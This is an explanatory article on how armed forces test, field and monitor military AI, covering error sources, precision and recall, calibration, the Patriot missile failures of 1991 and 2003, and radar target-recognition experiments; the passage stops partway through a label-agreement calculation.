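# How armed forces find and reduce errors in military AI, and how they decide that a system is ready, maintained and secure

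## How errors enter military AI, and what testing and readiness mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in camera and radar images, summarise intelligence and steer uncrewed vehicles. Some of this software is built into weapons. Much of the rest is decision aids, which inform or recommend military decisions but do not apply force. A fault in either kind can lead forces to attack the wrong target or miss a real threat.

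Most of the difficulty in testing military AI comes from machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, developers assemble training data, the labelled or unlabelled examples from which a model learns, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (hundreds of millions in some image recognisers) until its answers fit the examples. Testers can't check the resulting rules by reading them because nobody wrote them down. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), treats AI with hand-written rules as "just software" and reserves its special methods for machine learning.

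### One model from first images to retirement

Suppose an army commissions a model to identify missile launchers, tanks and lorries in drone video. Errors can enter at almost any stage of the model's life cycle, which runs from planning and data collection through use and updating to retirement. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 divides the cycle more finely, into pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning.

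A badly chosen goal introduces errors before anyone has collected data. The Pentagon's guidebook gives the example of a detector for chemical agents. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will penalise every miss heavily, false alarms will multiply, and troops may receive a device they cannot use. The vehicle model would also produce too many false alarms if its goal were to find as many launchers as possible.

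The developers then gather pictures. If most of their pictures of launchers were taken at parades, from ground level in summer with the launchers on tarmac, they won't represent what a drone will film over a winter forest, and the algorithm may associate the label "launcher" with the tarmac. Having too many pictures of one thing can also cause errors. Testers use the word "giraffing" for a model that reports giraffes in pictures without any because its training data contained too many giraffes.

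The people who label training images make mistakes. An annotator who labels a launcher as a fuel lorry puts that mistake into the model. If the same annotator also labels the test images, the test will count the model's wrong answer as right.

The model relies on a lot of ordinary code, which crops and rescales each frame, fits the model onto the drone's small processor and plots a position on a map. A bug in this code can ruin the output of a good model, for instance if the program scales brightness differently in training and in flight.

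In use, the model encounters distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in its training data and those it now works in. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained in the desert that struggles in jungle and a target recogniser that does well in clear weather but fails in fog. Smaller changes, such as a dirty camera lens, can also degrade performance.

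A system therefore needs an operating envelope, meaning the stated conditions, such as terrain, weather and target types, in which testers have shown that it works. An aircraft's envelope is fairly easy to write down because performance mostly changes smoothly inside it, and engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, according to the Pentagon's guidebook, no theory predicts where the exceptions lie, and they may turn up anywhere in the envelope.

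The system can also make errors when the model is right. If the software looks up each position in a database of military sites, and the database still lists as active a depot that closed two years ago, the system may correctly report a lorry there but wrongly describe the site as a working depot. Improving the model will not fix this error, because it comes from stale reference data.

Operators add errors of their own. They may run the model at night when testers tried it only by day. They may also accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Browne and Bailey point out the opposite error, in which operators ignore a good system because they distrust it.

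Later updates can fix one fault and introduce another. An opponent may also have tampered with the system at any stage. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a model behaves. Corrupting the test data instead can make a bad model look good. In an evasion attack, the opponent changes what the camera records, perhaps with a painted pattern, rather than the model itself. Retiring a system also carries a risk, because a unit may keep an old copy on a laptop, with faults that the developers have since fixed.

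These causes look alike to an operator when the system fails to flag a launcher in the frame. Finding the cause depends on records. The Pentagon recommends a "data card" for each dataset, listing its source, date, purpose, labels, alterations and known limits, and a similar card for each model. An army that buys a finished model may not have these records. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of vision models for defence, notes that weaknesses are harder to identify when the buyer knows little about the training data.

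### Why military data are scarce

Developers struggle to get the images they most want. Photographs of an enemy's newest equipment are rare. Much of the imagery from satellites and reconnaissance aircraft is classified, so the armed force that holds it may be unable to share it with the company that builds the model. The enemy also hides vehicles under nets and branches, or sets out decoys. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes the resulting datasets as often small and sensitive, with little variety available from public sources.

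For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), researchers had 24 training images for each of 15 classes of military vehicle. To test the effect of camouflage, they collected 303 pictures from the web. They found pictures of foliage and netting for only seven of the classes, and of multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, for only four. Most of the pictures were close-ups from ground level, so they are weak evidence of how the same vehicles would look from a drone.

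The problem is harder with radar. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather, but the image of a vehicle depends heavily on the viewing angle. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), training requires thousands of labelled examples at closely spaced angles over a wide range. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, and that camouflage or a change of equipment on the vehicle also alters the image. Yet in the standard experiment on MSTAR, a public radar dataset, developers train on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees, a difference of only two degrees (*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset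 with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, 2026).

Developers fill some of the gaps with synthetic data, which they make from 3D models or with image generators. This helps when it supplements real pictures. But the best synthetic radar images are realistic because they are based on detailed knowledge of the actual vehicles, and an army will seldom have such knowledge of its enemy's vehicles. Developers also don't know in advance which features of the data a model will rely on. They can check that the synthetic and real images are statistically alike, and then monitor whether the model's performance on the two diverges.

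Ukraine is an exception to the shortage of combat data. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. The platform that holds them, Avengers AI Labs, contains about 5 million images and video frames. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that in August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to it. Up to 12 British firms may train models there, but the data may not leave Ukraine's protected system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Allies' acceptance of these terms suggests that they have little such data themselves. The collection comes from one war, with its own terrain, weather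 and equipment, so a model trained on it could face distribution shift elsewhere.

### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision and recall describe most of what a target-recognition system gets right and wrong. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

Suppose the vehicle model classifies 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It correctly flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

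| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All vehicles | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The model has not malfunctioned. Launchers are rare, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. If *s* is the share of launchers among all vehicles, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other vehicles that the model wrongly flags, then

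precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

The same model's precision would be about 95% if half of the vehicles were launchers, but below 2% if only 10 of the 10,000 were. In the original case, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%, without detecting fewer launchers, for half of the alarms to be correct.

Because of this arithmetic, a 95% score from a test set with as many launchers as other vehicles does not carry over to a battlefield where launchers are rare. Testers may still build such a set because one with a single launcher per hundred vehicles needs a huge number of pictures. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can also mislead. The model above is about 95% accurate, but a program that always answers "not a launcher" would be 99% accurate without finding any launchers.

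Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A model usually attaches a confidence score to each answer and raises an alarm only when the score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed launchers. Calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence scores match how often it is right, is a separate property. Common summary scores such as F1 weigh precision and recall equally, which the Pentagon's guidebook criticizes because commanders rarely do.

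Whether a model is good enough depends on its use. For analysts, a shortlist that cuts 10,000 vehicles to 585 may be well worth having even though it misses ten launchers. If the same model triggered a weapon, it would be wrong more than five times in six. A published figure for one kind of error is therefore little help in judging a system. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has said that systems trained on the Avengers data help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to Antoniuk. That figure resembles recall, but nobody can work out the precision without a count of false alarms.

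### What each check is for

Armed forces collect such figures to build assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. Readiness criteria specify the evidence required before anyone may field or use a system. Technical maturity is only part of readiness, since Browne and Bailey argue that a model can rate high on the Pentagon's scale of technology readiness levels and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Several checks supply the evidence. The account of them here relies mainly on American documents, and other armed forces may divide the work differently.

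**Developmental testing** takes place during design, to find faults and check that a system meets its specification. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their images before training and score the finished model on those. Average scores are not enough, because a model can do well at every planned test point and fail badly between two of them. Testers therefore also search for the inputs on which it does worst, using each result to choose what to try next. They also check that the data are labelled correctly and that the images match the mission. Practice is still young here. In February 2025 the Pentagon had a rule that someone must approve such data for their intended use, but no official guidance on how to comply with it.

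**Operational testing** puts the system in front of typical users in realistic conditions to learn whether it works for its mission. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a binding manual, requires an independent test dataset that shares no item with the developers' own sets and that the developers never receive, because developers who know the test can unintentionally fit a model to it. The dataset must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Testers also ask whether soldiers can predict what the system will do and notice when it is outside the conditions it was designed for. They should judge this with ordinary troops, not engineers or hand-picked crews. Deciding how many trials are enough is a separate statistical problem. The manual does not yet cover generative AI, such as a chatbot that summarises intelligence.

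In a **legal weapons review**, government lawyers assess whether the state could lawfully use a weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine this for every new weapon. It is less clear whether the duty covers decision aids. The UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* records that a 2024 General Assembly resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, however. The United States and Russia voted against a follow-up resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

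**Security authorisation** is the decision to let software run on a military network. The responsible official asks whether an intruder could reach the data, the model or connected systems, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of the evidence comes from attacks that testers mount during development. In 2026 the Pentagon issued a manual for this testing that covers all its systems, as Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*.

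**Monitoring in use** checks whether the system still works. Analysts compare recent inputs with the training data and look for drift, a loss of performance as the world changes or the enemy adapts. This requires the system to record its inputs and outputs. No single mission needs those records, so designers have to plan for them early.

None of these checks can replace another. Legal approval of the vehicle model doesn't establish whether it works in fog, and a successful field trial with a crew doesn't show that the model's training images are safe from tampering.

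### Why a retrained model needs testing again

When monitoring shows drift, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. An engineer can often repair one function in ordinary software without touching the others, but retraining may change all of a model's internal numbers at once, so a change meant to improve recognition of one vehicle can alter the results for every other. In the severe form, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, a model gets worse at recognizing earlier classes as it learns new ones. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) treats this as a standing problem in radar target recognition, where new kinds of target keep arriving with only a few examples of each. Retraining also involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different models, as the Pentagon's manual acknowledges.

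An update can also do harm while improving the figure its makers care about. Suppose retraining raises the vehicle model's recall from 90 to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 5 to 8%. Among the same 10,000 vehicles, it now finds 95 launchers, five more than before, but raises 792 false alarms, an increase of 297. Precision drops from 15% to about 11%. The analysts' sense of when to doubt the system is also less reliable, because they developed it on the old version.

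Testers therefore run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version, and add new cases because the old test images may no longer resemble the battlefield. How much they repeat depends on the change. The manual requires programme managers to decide beforehand what will trigger another round of operational testing after fielding, and it instructs testers to support ways of going back to an earlier version if the new one does not work properly. All this costs money at a point when a weapons programme would normally be winding down its test teams and facilities, but the Pentagon's guidebook concludes that a programme using machine learning has to keep them.

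## The Patriot missile failures of 1991 and 2003

Weapons software failed in combat long before any of it used machine learning. Some of the best-documented failures involve Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Programmers wrote Patriot's rules by hand, so investigators could read the code and trace an error to particular instructions, which they can't do with a learned model. But they found that much of the trouble came from what the Army told its crews and how it used the system.

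### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot battery fired at it. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, to find out why. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to how Patriot's computer handled time.

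When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes radar returns only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud, but if the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing and the battery does not fire.

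Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert the count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100..., and the digits repeat for ever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers, a 1970s design, held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. GAO gives the resulting errors without this step, but its figures match a number with 23 binary places, presumably because the remaining bit held the sign. Instead of 0.1, the computer would have used

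838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046.

Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million ticks, and

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move from the centre of the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
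|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last figure about 575 metres. Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more, which took about 20 hours. Alpha Battery, which was responsible for Dhahran's air base, had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate was off by about five times that limit, too far to track a Scud at either speed. GAO does not explain why the error did not cancel out when the computer compared one clock reading with another.

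GAO also does not list the tests that Patriot had passed, but the design assumptions suggest how the fault could survive them. Engineers had built the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and they expected each battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. Four hours after a restart, the clock would be wrong by about 0.014 seconds, in which such an aircraft travels about 9 metres, so a test under those conditions would have shown almost no sign of the fault. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles two and a half times as fast, conditions outside those the system was designed for. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only when the system runs for a long time.

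The warning came from Israeli commanders, who recorded their Patriots' performance. The system had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the 20-hour limit could be calculated from these data (8 × 50/20 = 20), but Army officials did not do so. They assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours at a time.

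They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. They did not say how long was too long. Alpha Battery's run of more than 100 hours began at about the same time. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock to zero. The corrected software travelled by air and road through a war zone and reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

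### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

In 2003, Patriot made the opposite error and fired at things that were not missiles, partly because the crews left so much to the computer. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another.

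When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to direct each step of an engagement, so crews switched it on against Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode far too much after that war. In a 1992 paper, he warned of the danger, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

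Early on 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the US-led invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the Patriot battery itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors.

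One factor was the criteria programmed into the computer. Patriot recognises a hostile missile by its flight path and other features, and the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Broad criteria increase recall but reduce precision, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

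The computer also took account of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft answers a radio query with a code, and it treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not show. Ground crew had checked the encrypted form, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission.

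Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. This may be why they lacked the Mode 1 codes. It also left them without a full picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The Tornado was following the published return procedure, but the planners who wrote it had not allowed for the Patriots' positions and range. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because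 they did not know about the failure.

The Ministry of Defence said the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review of Patriot's history, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats, with little on recognising false alarms.

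US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but the British evidence suggests that tighter criteria or a little more time might also have prevented it, and the Army controlled both.

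### The F-16 and the Navy jet

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. In this case, people in the air made the identification error by mistaking the battery for an enemy one.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any Patriot fired, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

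Accounts of how this happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which one battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile heading for it and the unit it was defending. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. But the two reports were weak corroboration for each other, because whatever misleads one Patriot radar or computer may well mislead another.

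In Hawley's version, the system showed a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 instead.

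Hawley wrote his personal account 14 years later, but he had studied the inquiry documents in 2004, and he explains how the precaution itself could lead to a launch. Central Command's summary does not explain how the operators were misled. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley attributed to hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would discipline no one.

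### What tests had shown, and what they could not

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war and published a short summary of a classified report. The board judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success (Defense Science Board, 2005). Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements were confirmed successes and one was a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

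Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootings amount to an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. But the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets that US Patriots fired on. This is the problem of rare targets again, and it affects hand-written rules as much as learned ones. The board estimated that, with so many flights, the Patriots' 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for even very unlikely failures to occur.

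Testers had already found some of the faults. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified what it tracked, but later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and word of it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could. Staff of MANPRINT, the Army's programme for matching equipment to its users, saw signs of trouble in test results but did not raise the alarm. The usual response was to call such findings training problems and leave them for later. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that no one had shown the resolve to fix it.

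Further tests might have caught two more faults. Engineers could have cut the power to the Tornado's IFF in different ways and checked whether a warning appeared in the cockpit. A rehearsal could have shown that readying a launcher in automatic mode would fire it, but commanders had improvised that arrangement during the war.

The missing radios, the absent Mode 1 codes and the badly planned return route were failures in how the coalition used Patriot, and no test of its software would have revealed them. The classification criteria and the automatic mode are harder to categorize because both worked as designed. Broad criteria make sense against an enemy whose weapons are unknown, and the Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation. But neither suited a war in which friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.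 Operational testing can expose such a mismatch only if testers recreate the setting, with crowded skies, broken transponders and poor links to headquarters.

Others thought the Army should have restricted Patriot's use until it worked better. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who could not tell a missile from an aeroplane needed much tighter rules for opening fire.

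### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile could arrive before permission did. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested under attack. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, according to Hawley.

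The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and improving the flow of information between air-defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control over firing, which would require new software, displays and training. The British board made 12 recommendations, including a study of how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft's IFF should be checked after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure. Britain was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004.

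By December 2004 the Army had begun giving battalion command posts satellite radios and improving the software that identifies and classifies aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. An operational test in 2006 covered a larger software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, and a new coordination centre that was to take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that had led to them in 2003, were still far too common during the test. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so it was hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the software.

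His team came under heavy pressure to support the upgrade's release on the promise that problems would be fixed later. The request for release mostly left out the human problems. The Army's independent evaluator could make a programme manager produce a plan to fix faulty equipment, but it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible for training.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and it was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before they became fully proficient. For years Patriot had been subject to a requirement for "positive human control", similar to one in the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, but Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having someone at the console. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests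 of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

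## A target recogniser that was confident and wrong

Soldiers who have learned to question a computer still need to know which of its answers to doubt. A model's confidence scores should help them decide, but in December 2021 a US Air Force general described a test in which the scores were badly misleading.

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior staff officer for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target recogniser. The model did well at first, using data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on this second task at "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training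 data, not the algorithm. Nothing in his account suggests data poisoning.

Very little of the design is public. Simpson's account omits the model, the sensors and the number of images. It also does not define a correct answer, so the 25% could reflect missed missiles, false alarms or both. Later retellings have made the result sound firmer than it is. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the system had scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test.

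### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Researchers often summarise calibration with a figure called expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each confidence band. Testers sort a model's answers into bands, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each band they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, ignoring their signs and giving more weight to bands with more answers:

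ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a band, *N* the total number of answers, *a* the share of the band's answers that were right and *c* the band's average confidence.

If every answer in Simpson's test had a confidence of 90%, they would all fall in one band, and the ECE would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. An analyst who trusted the scores would expect 10 wrong answers in every 100 but would get 75.

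The 90% may instead have been an average. The ECE would then be at least 65 points, but it could be higher. Suppose the model gave 80 answers with 95% confidence and got 9 right, and gave 20 answers with 70% confidence and got 16 right. Its average confidence would still be 90% and its accuracy 25%, but the ECE would be 0.8 × 0.8375 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.69, or 69 points. Simpson might also have meant that the model was highly confident about 90% of its answers, in which case his figures aren't enough to calculate the ECE.

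A low ECE does not make a model useful. If the Air Force's model had given every answer a confidence of 25%, it would have been perfectly calibrated even though three-quarters of its answers were wrong. ECE also usually leaves out missiles that the model never flagged, because they have no confidence score. And it measures calibration only under the conditions of the test. The same model may have been well calibrated on the oblique images, so testers could have found a low ECE in the laboratory without learning that the model would fail under other conditions.

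Developers can rescale confidence scores to match accuracy, but they need labelled images from the new conditions to do this. Users also need rules for acting on the scores. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, found little military doctrine on how to handle confidence scores. Shelby Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images for the US government. She argues that without such doctrine, organisations fall back on checking everything by hand.

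### Changing one condition at a time

Simpson's two tasks differed in the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles, so the result can't show which change caused the failure. Two settings for each make eight possible combinations, of which Simpson described two. Testing the other six would have shown whether, for instance, the recogniser also failed on overhead images from the first sensor. The developers would then have known what kind of images to collect.

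Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, isolated the effect of angle in radar images. The experiment used ATRNet-STAR, a public dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle, which a radar viewed from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Each network learned from 230 images of each type, whether these came from one angle or several, so the amount of data could not explain any difference in the scores. For networks that had seen only one angle, the results were:

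| Difference between training and test angle | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 87% | 83–89% |
| 15° | 58% | 42–72% |
| 30° | 39% | 30–47% |
| 45° | 26% | 22–30% |

Guessing would score 2.5%. The last row looks like Simpson's result, but that may be a coincidence, because the kinds of sensor in the Air Force test are unknown.

Accuracy could vary widely at the same gap, which the averages don't show. With a 15-degree gap, a network trained on images at 30 degrees scored 71% at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 42% at 60. A wider mix of training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. In tests at 45 degrees, training on a mix of 15- and 30-degree images gave 64%, less than training on 30-degree images alone, because the 15-degree images had replaced more useful ones at 30 degrees. A developer who can obtain only a few hundred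 images should therefore first find out the angles from which the system will view its targets.

Terrain can mislead a network in another way. Shaya blacked out the vehicles in MSTAR, the older set of military radar images, leaving a frame of background 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. The network identified the vehicle type correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types. On ATRNet-STAR the figure was 63%. The backgrounds therefore indicate the vehicle type, so a network can score well without learning much about vehicles.

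This shortcut does harm on new terrain. Networks trained on ATRNet-STAR's two simplest scenes scored 97% on held-out images of those scenes but 23% on three more cluttered ones. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised the score on the new scenes to 31%, which recovered only a small part of the loss. SARATR-X, a larger model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, made better use of the background than the ordinary network did. With the vehicles visible, the two scored the same on MSTAR, so the standard test could not reveal this difference.

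How developers choose the test images also affects the score. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. If developers split a collection at random, some test images will be near-copies of training images, and the model can score well by memorising the training images. ATRNet-STAR's standard test uses a random split, and Shaya's network scored 91% on it. A safer method is to hold back whole scenes, flights or individual vehicles for testing.

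Reporting scores by angle, weather and terrain requires many test images. Four angles, three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and ten vehicle types make 360 combinations. With 20 images of each, testers would need 7,200 images, and the results would still be rough. A model that got 15 out of 20 right for one combination could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Testers may have to choose the combinations that matter most to the mission.

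They can also use software to look for weak spots. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses vision-language models, which connect pictures with words, to find groups of images on which a classifier keeps failing. Nobody has to guess beforehand which condition will cause trouble. The paper's military pictures include video from trials in France and Norway, with bad weather, camouflage and small objects.

### Auditing the labels and the dataset

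All these scores depend on correct labels. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort since 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in satellite images, had trouble getting them from the start. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that it first relied on volunteers from the armed services. They labelled inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The project then tried several companies, with varying success. In 2024 the NGA, which had taken over Maven's image recognition the year before, announced a competition for labelling work worth up to about $700 million (Federal News Network, *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition*, 2024).

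To audit labels, a second annotator labels a sample of the images without seeing the first annotator's answers. Simple agreement between the two can look better than it is when targets are rare. Suppose two people each sort the same 1,000 vehicles into launchers and others. They agree on 30 launchers and 930 other vehicles, and each also marks 20 launchers that the other does not. They agree on 96% of the vehicles. But each has called 5% of the vehicles launchers, so they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% by chance alone. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

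κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

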